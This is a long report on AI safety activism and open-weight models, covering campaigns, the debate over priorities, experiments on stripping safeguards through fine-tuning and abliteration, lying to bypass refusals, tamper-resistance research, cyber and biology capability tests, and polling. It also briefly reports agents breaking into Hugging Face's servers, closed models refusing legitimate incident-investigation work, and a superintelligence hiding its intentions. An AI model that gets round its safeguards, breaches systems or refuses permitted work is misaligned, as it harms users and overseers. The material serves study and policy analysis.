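
ControlAI's campaigning has been narrow from the start. Before the British summit in 2023, the Campaign for AI Safety put up a few billboards to call for a pause on AI scaling (training ever larger models) and reported that ControlAI was running a bigger campaign in London. It was also publicising a poll about AI that exceeds human abilities. In August 2026, the home page of ControlAI's campaign, *Superintelligent AI*, contained one demand, a ban on developing superintelligent AI.

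In September 2026 Andrea Miotti again called for a ban on superintelligence in two opinion pieces. A resignation at Anthropic had just put the risk of extinction in the news, and several chief executives had called for "pacing" AI development. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argued that slowing down would do nothing about the threat. He pointed to a bill to ban superintelligence that Alex Sobel, a British MP, had introduced on 8 September with support from several parties, and said that ControlAI had shared its own draft with congressional offices of both American parties. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, he urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

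He was careful to say that AI in general is vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. This makes it harder for ControlAI to also campaign against open weights, because most open-weight models are the ordinary AI that he tells legislators they can keep.

### The July 2026 letter, and silence

In July 2026 Nvidia and many other technology companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, while American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese ones. A group actively campaigning on weight release would have had good reason to comment. PauseAI and ControlAI do not appear to have commented publicly on the letter, and it is less clear whether StopAI did.

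Silence about the letter is hard to interpret. ControlAI speaks publicly only about extinction from superintelligence, so a letter about business access to cheaper models falls outside its subject. PauseAI has no such rule, and it could have objected on the basis of its written view that governments should stop the open-sourcing of dangerous models. It may have been busy, or have judged that an argument with most of the technology industry would distract from its campaign for a pause, so its silence does not show that it agreed with the letter.

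Other people worried about AI responded, though mostly without demanding a ban. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, warns about misuse and, like Miotti in 2024, says that attackers generally have the advantage over defenders, but it does not call for an end to weight release. Dave Kasten, a co-author of *A Narrow Path*, expected the government to act. He predicted that the American security establishment would never let private individuals pose threats on the scale of a nation state, and the only question for him was whether and when open-weight models would reach that point.

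Some supporters of the letter suspected Anthropic, which had not signed it. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) answered that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thought the signatories were opposing an agenda that "mostly doesn't exist".

The subject then faded again. On 24 September, after a month of intense public argument about AI safety, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what to do about open weights had received "surprisingly little attention". He wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so he has a reason to find the lack of attention surprising, but his observation fits what the activists were doing that month.

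The street protests that did grow in 2026 were about data centres. On 18 July, Humans First, a conservative campaign group, coordinated 142 protests against them in 42 American states. According to the Center for AI Safety, the protesters were concerned about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water. Data centres have neighbours, unlike published weights, and I suspect this matters more for turnout than how dangerous either one is.

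### The argument over priorities

In August 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued for leaving weights alone. He wrote that nobody would admit to leading the opposition to open weights, so some supporters of open weights suspected AI safety advocates and pause activists. He thought this guess was reasonable but wrong. Most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral", he wrote, and he knew of none that made the issue a centrepiece of its activism, though he said he might have missed one. A few had proposed policies that open-weight models could not survive, but they treated this as collateral damage.

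He argues for neutrality on the grounds that governments hate paying to prevent disasters but overreact after a small one, so advocates should push for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He gives the example of a takeover by superintelligent AI, since a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready. With criminal hacking, some companies would lose billions of dollars, and then the public would panic and governments would ban open weights.

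Alexander spends longer on bioterrorism, which is the harder case. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, so the first sign might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He expects governments to act at that point. The best objection, which he raises himself, is that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may try one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase.

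But open weights have many supporters, and they are sure they are right. He thinks fighting them in advance would use up all the safety movement's political capital and still fail. He thinks advocates should state their prediction honestly and take no action. They could still support good policies that happen to harm open weights, as long as they admitted the harm.

The argument depends on a ban still being useful after the first disaster. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026), posted on LessWrong in November, gives a reason to doubt this by applying Elmore's point about irreversibility to biology. Anything a model can teach about biological weapons will be as deadly in 2035 as it is now, and a ban after an attack would leave the model that helped the attacker in circulation. Alexander could reply that the ban would still stop the next, stronger model, which is the one that matters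 if progress is gradual, as he assumes. That reply fails if the danger increases suddenly.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, agrees with Alexander about how governments behave but is much less relaxed about it. He titled part of his July commentary "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He gives the familiar reason that anyone can remove the safeguards. He concedes that the level at which this becomes dangerous has turned out to be higher than he expected, and that someone might accept the danger for the benefits.

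He expects open models to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos within about a year. He thinks society will then repair some software in time and live with some damage, and he doubts that the open models themselves can be made safe. He also thinks waiting has a drawback that Alexander leaves out. Once dangerous models are everywhere, a government that wants control has to watch what people do with their computers, so refusing to publish the model would have left everyone freer. Jeremy Howard had argued in 2023 that restricting weights would require that kind of surveillance. Each may be right about a different stage, since stopping a few large companies from publishing weights needs little surveillance, while stopping the use of files that millions already have needs a great deal.

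danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, makes a narrower argument for the movement's own purposes. The author works at a company that serves open-weight models and says so at the top. The greatest danger, in this view, is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors until nobody can contain them. The remedy is to stop frontier development, and that "does not require banning open weight models" or data centres. Current open models are not capable enough to improve themselves in this way. Other laboratories could not use them to do it either, because the research takes enormous amounts of computing.

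Alexander makes a similar point in a footnote. In 2016, he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they assumed that anyone with the algorithm could become a frontier lab. It turned out that people can use a published model without being able to build a better one.

The author's employer is a reason for caution, but the argument holds up reasonably well for the danger it addresses. It barely covers crime or terrorism. That difference in focus also explains why danielms and Hedlin disagree about the gap between open and closed models. danielms thinks the gap in AI research ability is probably widening, while Hedlin thinks the general gap is narrowing and cites a British government estimate from July 2026 that open models trail by only four to seven months in cyber ability. Both could be true, and the first gap is more relevant to concerns about self-improvement, the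 second to concerns about hackers.

An earlier essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, estimates that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help would cause around 100,000 additional deaths a year on average. Its author worries more about an AI takeover, which could kill most or all of humanity, and thinks open weights might lower that risk by helping safety researchers and making the public more aware of AI. If so, an activist who cares only about extinction might have a reason to welcome the releases. The estimate of deaths is one person's judgement, and the supposed benefit to safety research is also hard to measure.

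Others think the near-term danger deserves more attention than it gets. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that many developers of open models include few safeguards, so there is often little for an attacker to remove. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, objects that each developer decides alone whether to publish, with no shared standards. None of the three groups has campaigned for such standards, which would be a more modest demand than a ban.

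### Alexander's claim against the record

The record supports Alexander on the main point. No campaign by PauseAI, ControlAI or StopAI after September 2023 focused mainly on weight release. The exception is the Meta protest, which he does not mention and which one person organised outside PauseAI's official programme.

"Quietly neutral" is less accurate, because each of the three groups has objected in writing to at least some releases. They have a view on releasing weights but have chosen not to campaign on it. Leicht's remark that no one is trying to ban open source also needs correcting, since StopAI is seeking a ban, at least in writing.

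Alexander's description of collateral damage fits PauseAI and ControlAI well. Their practice is less consistent with his advice that advocates should admit the damage. ControlAI tells legislators that other AI development can continue and has never said plainly whether its licences would let a company publish a large model's weights.

His prediction that a fight would fail and use up all the movement's political capital is untested, because nobody has fought one. The Meta protest is the closest example, and it is slight evidence against the prediction. It got press coverage and attracted at least one person whom a call for a pause would have put off, but it had an obvious opponent in Meta. By 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all signed the July letter, and Hedlin's examples of the most capable open-weight models all came from Chinese developers, which had no San Francisco offices where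 activists could protest.

By the end of 2026, the public argument among people who fear advanced AI was about slowing or stopping its development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November. It would let a government block unsafe models and might impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". danielms supports that bill as the way to stop frontier development and thinks doing so doesn't require a ban on open weights.

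## Experiments on whether safeguards survive release

The slogans at the Meta protest assumed that anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights and that this makes publishing them dangerous. People on both sides tend to argue about these two claims together, but they need different experiments. To test the first, researchers remove a model's safeguards and count how often it still refuses. To test the second, they have to find out what an attacker could do with the model but not without it, which is much harder. Experiments since 2023 strongly support the first claim but have not settled the second.

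### Removing refusals

In October 2023, the month after the protest, Xianjun Yang and colleagues showed in a paper subtitled "The ease of subverting safely-aligned language models" that fine-tuning could undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments, the earliest also from 2023, in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safeguards too, so a hobbyist could weaken them by accident. Several of these experiments were done on closed models, through services that let customers fine-tune them. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't guarantee that safeguards will hold, but a developer who notices the problem can shut such a service down.

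OpenAI later confirmed the result on its own open-weight model. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, the company gave the model extra training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

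A newer method, abliteration, finds and cancels the pattern in the weights by which a model recognises harmful requests. In a Financial Times test in May 2026, stripping the safeguards took under 10 minutes. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works against terrorist activity online, measured the effect across more than 130 models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes how the nonprofit sent them hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. Each model got a score out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with more weight on the more serious subjects.

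Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97 on the test, and an abliterated version, with its safeguards removed, scored about 3. Every abliterated model failed. Open-weight models with their safeguards intact did about as well as closed ones, which suggests that developers of open models are not generally careless about refusals. Intact safeguards were also fairly easy to get around by lying. One open-weight model helped seven to eight times as often when the testers said they were researchers instead of terrorists. Removing the safeguards therefore makes less difference to someone who lies well than the fall from 97 to 3 suggests.

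Even simple methods of removing a model's safeguards take some technical skill, but most people who want a stripped model can download one that somebody else has stripped. According to Tech Against Terrorism, abliterated versions of popular models appear online less than three days after release. In one case it found files advertised as an abliterated version of an Alibaba model within a day, and ran one of them on a laptop.

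Counts of these models vary widely. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk apparently from late 2025, Casper said that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" would turn up some 7,000 models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models with tags of this kind in July 2026. Tech Against Terrorism counted over 29,000 repositories a few months later. These figures don't show that the number quadrupled in one summer, because the first comes from a keyword search, the second from tags and the third from how repositories are advertised, and several repositories may hold repackaged copies of the same model. A label also doesn't prove that a model will answer dangerous questions, and Casper and colleagues list testing models by the thousand as an unsolved problem.

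Removing refusals also has legitimate uses. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that "abliterated" does not mean "harmful". When his company investigated a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, advanced closed models wrongly classified the work as an attack and refused to help, so staff used Chinese open-weight models. Nous Research, a laboratory in Texas, retrained a Chinese model to remove political censorship. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that, by the laboratory's own measure, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1% after training on about 53 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on nearly 40,000 times as much text. An outsider can use relatively little training to change what a developer taught a model, including caution or loyalty to a government.

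### Safeguards that resist tampering

Developers could refute the activists' first claim by building safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but progress has been slow. Researchers measure resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once to fit a small batch of examples. Inventors of a defence often report that it holds against thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack these defences, the best last several hundred steps and many fail within dozens.

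Unlearning methods try to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes attacks that defeated the best of these methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. The model had probably never lost the knowledge, since the examples that restored it were unrelated.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start seems to work better than adding safeguards after training. Researchers from EleutherAI, Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, filtered material about biological hazards out of a model's training text. Casper, who worked on the project, says the resulting model resisted tampering about ten times as well as models that researchers had tried to make safe after training. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training,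 though it discarded many harmless documents. The model could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer.

OpenAI tried a milder form of filtering on gpt-oss by roughly halving its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. They found that gpt-oss knew about as much biology as expected, possibly because half a dataset is enough to learn from.

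Filtering is harder for hacking, because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge to find flaws. Moonshot AI attempted it in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related training data but keeping general programming. On the company's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for an unfiltered version, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered version failed twice as often but still beat the model it replaced. Nobody independent has checked the figures, and they cover only the model as Moonshot built it. An attacker could try to restore the missing skills by fine-tuning.

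Papers test defences with different attacks and measures, so it is hard to compare them and say which is best. To make results comparable, *TamperBench* (2026) runs the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, still lists the real-world effectiveness of such defences as a gap in the evidence.

Even a much better defence might deter few attackers. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence ten times as strong would raise the cost to hundreds. Getting suitable training data could be harder, but researchers do not yet know how much of an obstacle it is.

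### Marginal risk and the test of gpt-oss

The activists' second claim depends on marginal risk, which is the expected harm if a developer publishes a model minus the expected harm if it does not. Without the release, an attacker still has search engines, textbooks, other developers' published models, and any closed model that can be tricked into helping. Absolute risk is all the harm the model could help cause, even if the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere.

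The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends on what attackers can already get from closed models. An open-weight model as capable as the best closed one adds almost nothing if attackers can easily trick the closed model, but a great deal if the closed model's safeguards hold. This risk therefore grows as closed developers get better at stopping misuse.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most thorough attempt by a developer to measure this before a release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars to spend on computing but could not train a similar model from scratch. Besides removing refusals, they used OpenAI's own methods to train the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They collected specialist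 data and trained the model to use a web browser for the biology work, and used 264 practice challenges for hacking.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, its closed model. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. Extra training in hacking made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the hacking tests, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

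OpenAI's threshold for concern is "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach this level. OpenAI published the weights.

The study supports OpenAI's view that gpt-oss added little risk in August 2025. The researchers did not give competing open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already download, which would make the marginal risk of gpt-oss even smaller. But they admit that their tools were simple and their training data limited, so a real attacker might have drawn more dangerous capabilities from the model. OpenAI was also assessing its own product against a threshold it had set itself.

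Having an outsider run the tests would not have solved a more serious problem. CFG objects that OpenAI measured its release against a baseline that keeps shifting, and Wallace and colleagues raise a similar concern themselves. If each developer compares its model only with those already available, a series of small steps can reach a dangerous level without any one step looking large. If ten releases in a row were each 5% more capable than the one before, the tenth would be 63% more capable than whatever was available before the first. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well. PauseAI's proposed deployment test avoids this problem because it looks only at what a model can do, but it would also block models that give attackers nothing new.

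### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI gave two leading Chinese open-weight models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several simulated networks to attack. The best-known network, "The Last Ones", requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then looked for closed models that had done about as well.

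| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

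AISI's headline figure for how far open models lag behind closed ones, which Hedlin cites, is 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months in its 2025 tests. That range describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open models. DeepSeek's model did worse on the long attack than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what a criminal would have to do. Its tests probably understate the open models' abilities slightly, since it did not tune its setup to them.

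Other measurements are broadly consistent with AISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag for GLM-5.3, a later version, on an Epoch AI index. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models about a year behind in general ability, using 2025 data.

Kimi K3 shows why measuring a model's lag in months can mislead. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, found that the model reached step 17 of the network attack The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the strongest models gained full control of the target about 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did. Yet it completed the whole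 network attack in one run out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Miotti's point that attackers need only one success applies here, even though the average makes the model look far behind.

An attacker can therefore make up for a weaker model by trying more often, especially if each try is cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Wallace and colleagues calculated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws at home could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live network would probably attract attention. The simulated networks in AISI's July tests had no defenders who could have noticed failed attacks.

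The closed models have since moved further ahead. In December 2026, AISI reported that in every run they completed, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened simulated network with no deliberate weak route into it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them an easier start than intended. If open models stay four to seven months behind, people could download a model this capable some time in 2027. However, AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

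Astral Codex Ten's case for waiting before restricting open weights is based on an assumed lead of about six months, which AISI's figures narrowly support for now.

### The laboratory trial

Biology is where activists and their critics disagree most about what a model adds, and until 2026 most of the evidence came from written tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people from around Boston with little or no hands-on experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from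 its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. Of those with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. The group with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

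This result does not prove that models don't help. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to succeed. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The data rule out only a very large effect and are consistent with anything from slight hindrance to substantial help.

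All the models in the trial were closed, but with their filters off they are a reasonable stand-in for an open-weight model of the same strength whose safeguards have been removed. If open models trail closed ones by about a year, people could download models of that strength by about mid-2026. For those models, the trial is mild evidence against the activists' second claim. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about people who already have some training and can tell when a model's advice is wrong.

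The design also left out parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A model might help with these steps, or they might stop an amateur long before its advice mattered. No participant wanted to hurt anyone, and none of these experiments can measure how many people would attempt an attack if the help were available, which matters as much to the expected harm as the quality of the help. Tech Against Terrorism looked for signs that extremists were using the models in its study and found one extremist chatbot. Either few extremists want such help, or running a model on a private computer leaves little for investigators to find.

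### Getting more out of old weights

A test on release day measures only what people can do with a model at that time, and methods for using the same weights improve later. Casper and colleagues describe "capability overhangs", abilities that a model has but ordinary tests do not reveal. They cite work in which fine-tuning on a few examples, and letting a model reason for longer, raised its performance well above what its developer had advertised. Software that lets a model search the web, keep notes or split a job among several copies can have a similar effect. Most of the biology gains in OpenAI's gpt-oss study came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, neither of which requires new biological knowledge in the weights.

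These later gains are the best argument for the protesters' emphasis on irreversibility, because they can make a model more dangerous after its developer has lost control of it, even if the model passed a test done in good faith.

The marginal risk of an old model can fall even as people learn to do more with it, because attackers will usually switch to something newer and stronger. Llama 2, for example, adds very little to what anyone can download today. This decline in risk depends on developers continuing to publish new models. Under a ban on new releases, attackers would have nothing newer to switch to, so better methods would raise the marginal risk of the last models published before the ban.

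## Opinion polls and studies of protest

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether they want a pause in AI development, but rarely whether companies should publish model weights. Only one national poll, from September 2023, seems to have asked about weights directly and published a figure. Its sponsor campaigns for stricter rules on AI. Researchers have hardly studied AI protests, though they have studied climate protests in some detail.

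### Polls on publishing weights

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank, paid YouGov to survey 1,118 voters online between 2 and 6 September 2023. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reported that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it (margin of error 3.2 points). AIPI released the result on 13 September, six days before Holly Elmore announced the protest at Meta.

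AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, gives the choice in an AIPI poll as "we should open source powerful AI models" or we should not, and adds that respondents first read brief arguments. AIPI expected few people to know what weights were, so it simplified the question and accepted some loss of precision. Some respondents may have pictured the release of computer code, or free access to a chatbot. TIME also confused weights with code when it reported on a later AIPI poll, of 1,040 Americans in June 2024, and described open-source AI as releasing a model's "source code". It wrote that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, but gave no figure.

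A second release from the 2023 survey, AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, reports that 65% put keeping AI away from bad actors first, while 22% put providing its benefits to everyone first. The protesters saw the trade-off this way. Jeremy Howard would have described it as a choice between wide access and control by a few companies, and the release reports no question about that. AIPI says openly that it wants to "pressure lawmakers to take action". The margin is still large, though, and a neutral pollster might well have found more opposition to open release than support for it too.

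Ipsos used the word "weights" in a July 2023 poll of 1,000 people, which AI Impacts lists. In that poll, 72% supported and 16% opposed companies investing in security to protect model weights, which Ipsos called "the most important part of an AI system" in the question. But the question was about theft, and people who want Meta to protect its weights from theft may not object to Meta releasing them.

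Later polls touch on weights only indirectly, mostly through questions about rival countries. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), a January survey of 1,228 people, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries and 15% did not. Publishing weights makes them available in every country, so a strict export ban would stop American companies from releasing powerful open-weight models. The question mentioned several objections, including that controls would be hard to enforce without threatening open-source AI, but the result doesn't show how many respondents considered that one.

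None of the 35 questions in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, concerns open weights. In one related question, voters were asked whether the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch"; 86% agreed and 6% disagreed. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% of adults supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system. The strongest open-weight models could not satisfy either principle, but respondents were probably not thinking of those models. No pollster seems to have published a question about the summer 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models.

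### The 64% to 69% that PauseAI cites

In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI claims that the American public "strongly supports a pause (64%-69%)". The April 2026 version gives the same range.

The upper figure matches a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023. The question first told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and then asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Strong supporters made up 41% and moderate supporters 28%, while 13% were opposed and 18% unsure, so "strongly supports" overstates the result. A LessWrong post about the poll, *46% of Americans are concerned about extinction*, praised the pollster but warned that the preamble may have influenced the answers. PauseAI may instead have had a Sentience Institute survey in mind,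 which also found 69.1% support for a six-month pause, according to PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*.

The source of PauseAI's 64% figure is less clear. None of the questions about a pause listed by AI Impacts or PauseAI has that result. The Future of Life Institute, which funds PauseAI, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. PulseAugur's *US adults favor strong AI regulation, pause on superhuman systems*, an automated summary, reports that 64% of them wanted no AI at or beyond human level until developers could prove it safe. However, PauseAI first published its figure a year before that survey.

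PauseAI's range comes from the high end of 2023 poll results. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, asked nearly the same question as YouGov, but wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and added that others disagreed. It estimated support at 51%. The added counterargument alone doesn't explain the difference, because one version of YouGov's question also included a statement of opposition and still got 60% support.

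In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of respondents favoured a pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations exist.

| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause on some AI development, after a preamble about the open letter | 69% | 13% |
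| 11 April 2023 | YouGov | 1,000 citizens | Six-month pause on some AI development | 58% | 23% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Pause on some AI research, with views on both sides | 51% | 25% |
| July 2023 | AIPI and YouGov | 1,001 voters | "Legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
| July–August 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | 67% | 16% |
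| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, against no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | The same | Nearly the same ban, against mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% |

The last two rows matter most for PauseAI because the ban AIPI described, which would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, is close to PauseAI's own policy. The ban won by 46 points against no regulation but lost by 45 against rules requiring companies to build in safety measures. AIPI had found the same pattern in January 2025, when a similar ban won 48% to 18% and then lost 20% to 58%. In the June 2026 poll, support for banning new local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative changed from no AI rules to guardrails, although AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* points out that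 the data centre ban was worded identically both times.

AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, told TIME in 2024 that voters did not see stopping AI as an option and wanted "some third way". PauseAI can fairly answer that its proposal competes with the weak rules Americans have now. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that, in a Data for Progress poll of over 1,300 likely voters, more than two-thirds agreed with the Sanders–Casar bill's plan to halt advanced development until a new regulator sets rules, and to ban superintelligence completely.

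Almost all these polls are American, although PauseAI wants an international treaty and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, 43% of students opposed a worldwide six-month pause and 35% supported it. Some of these students will go on to build such models, but they are not a representative sample of the Chinese public.

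### From a pause to weights

A person can support a pause on building new AI models and still want the weights of existing ones shared widely, so that a few companies do not control them. Matthew Barnett, who planned to join the Meta protest, opposed a pause but wanted to restrict the release of weights. Many voters may be closer to his position. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 71% cared more about keeping powerful AI from America's enemies than about developers' freedom to innovate, which people can do without wanting a pause.

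It is just as hard to infer views on open weights from support for guardrails. AIPI's respondents chose an option requiring companies to build safety measures into their models, but the question didn't mention that a user can remove such measures from an open-weight model in minutes. That information might turn some respondents against open weights. Others might change their minds again on hearing that Chinese models would remain available, or that outside researchers use open weights to find faults. A good poll on open weights would have to present both kinds of fact, so it would measure how people react to a short briefing.

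Rethink Priorities worried that even its pause question might produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot when asked. Such answers can be unstable, as questions about extinction show. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) compares two surveys in which the median estimates of the risk from AI over roughly a century were 1% and 15%. It argues that the true figure must be much lower than 15%, because people rank several other dangers above AI.

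Polls differ even on whether Americans are excited or concerned about AI. In March 2026 the nonprofit Fathom found that 40% were excited, 23% were concerned and 35% were both, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Three months later AIPI found 18% excited and 56% concerned. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the samples and answer options, though opinion may also have soured a little between the polls.

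*What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) reported a poll with paired choices that touched on open source. Respondents preferred keeping Americans safe from AI over staying ahead of China, by a margin of 15 points. A second question offered a choice between more secure models, which would protect against Chinese competition, and less secure ones, which might protect free speech. The option of keeping advanced AI from China won by 43 points. The article concluded that few people shared the free-speech argument for open-source AI. But the question described the free-speech models as less secure, which supporters of open source dispute.

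Sponsors influence results through such choices and by deciding which results to publish. AI Impacts warns that Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may have agendas, and calls AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization". But a sponsor's slant doesn't always raise the level of support a poll finds. AIPI's 49% in July 2023 is the lowest support for a pause in the table, probably because "legally enforced" sounds more serious than a six-month pause.

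### What protest research can say

No published experiment seems to have tested how AI protests change opinion. The closest is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 respondents. In every demographic group, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least. This favours Peter Park's emphasis on present harms at the Meta protest over ControlAI's single message about extinction. It doesn't settle the matter, because ControlAI's staff mostly need to persuade a few hundred legislators rather than the public.

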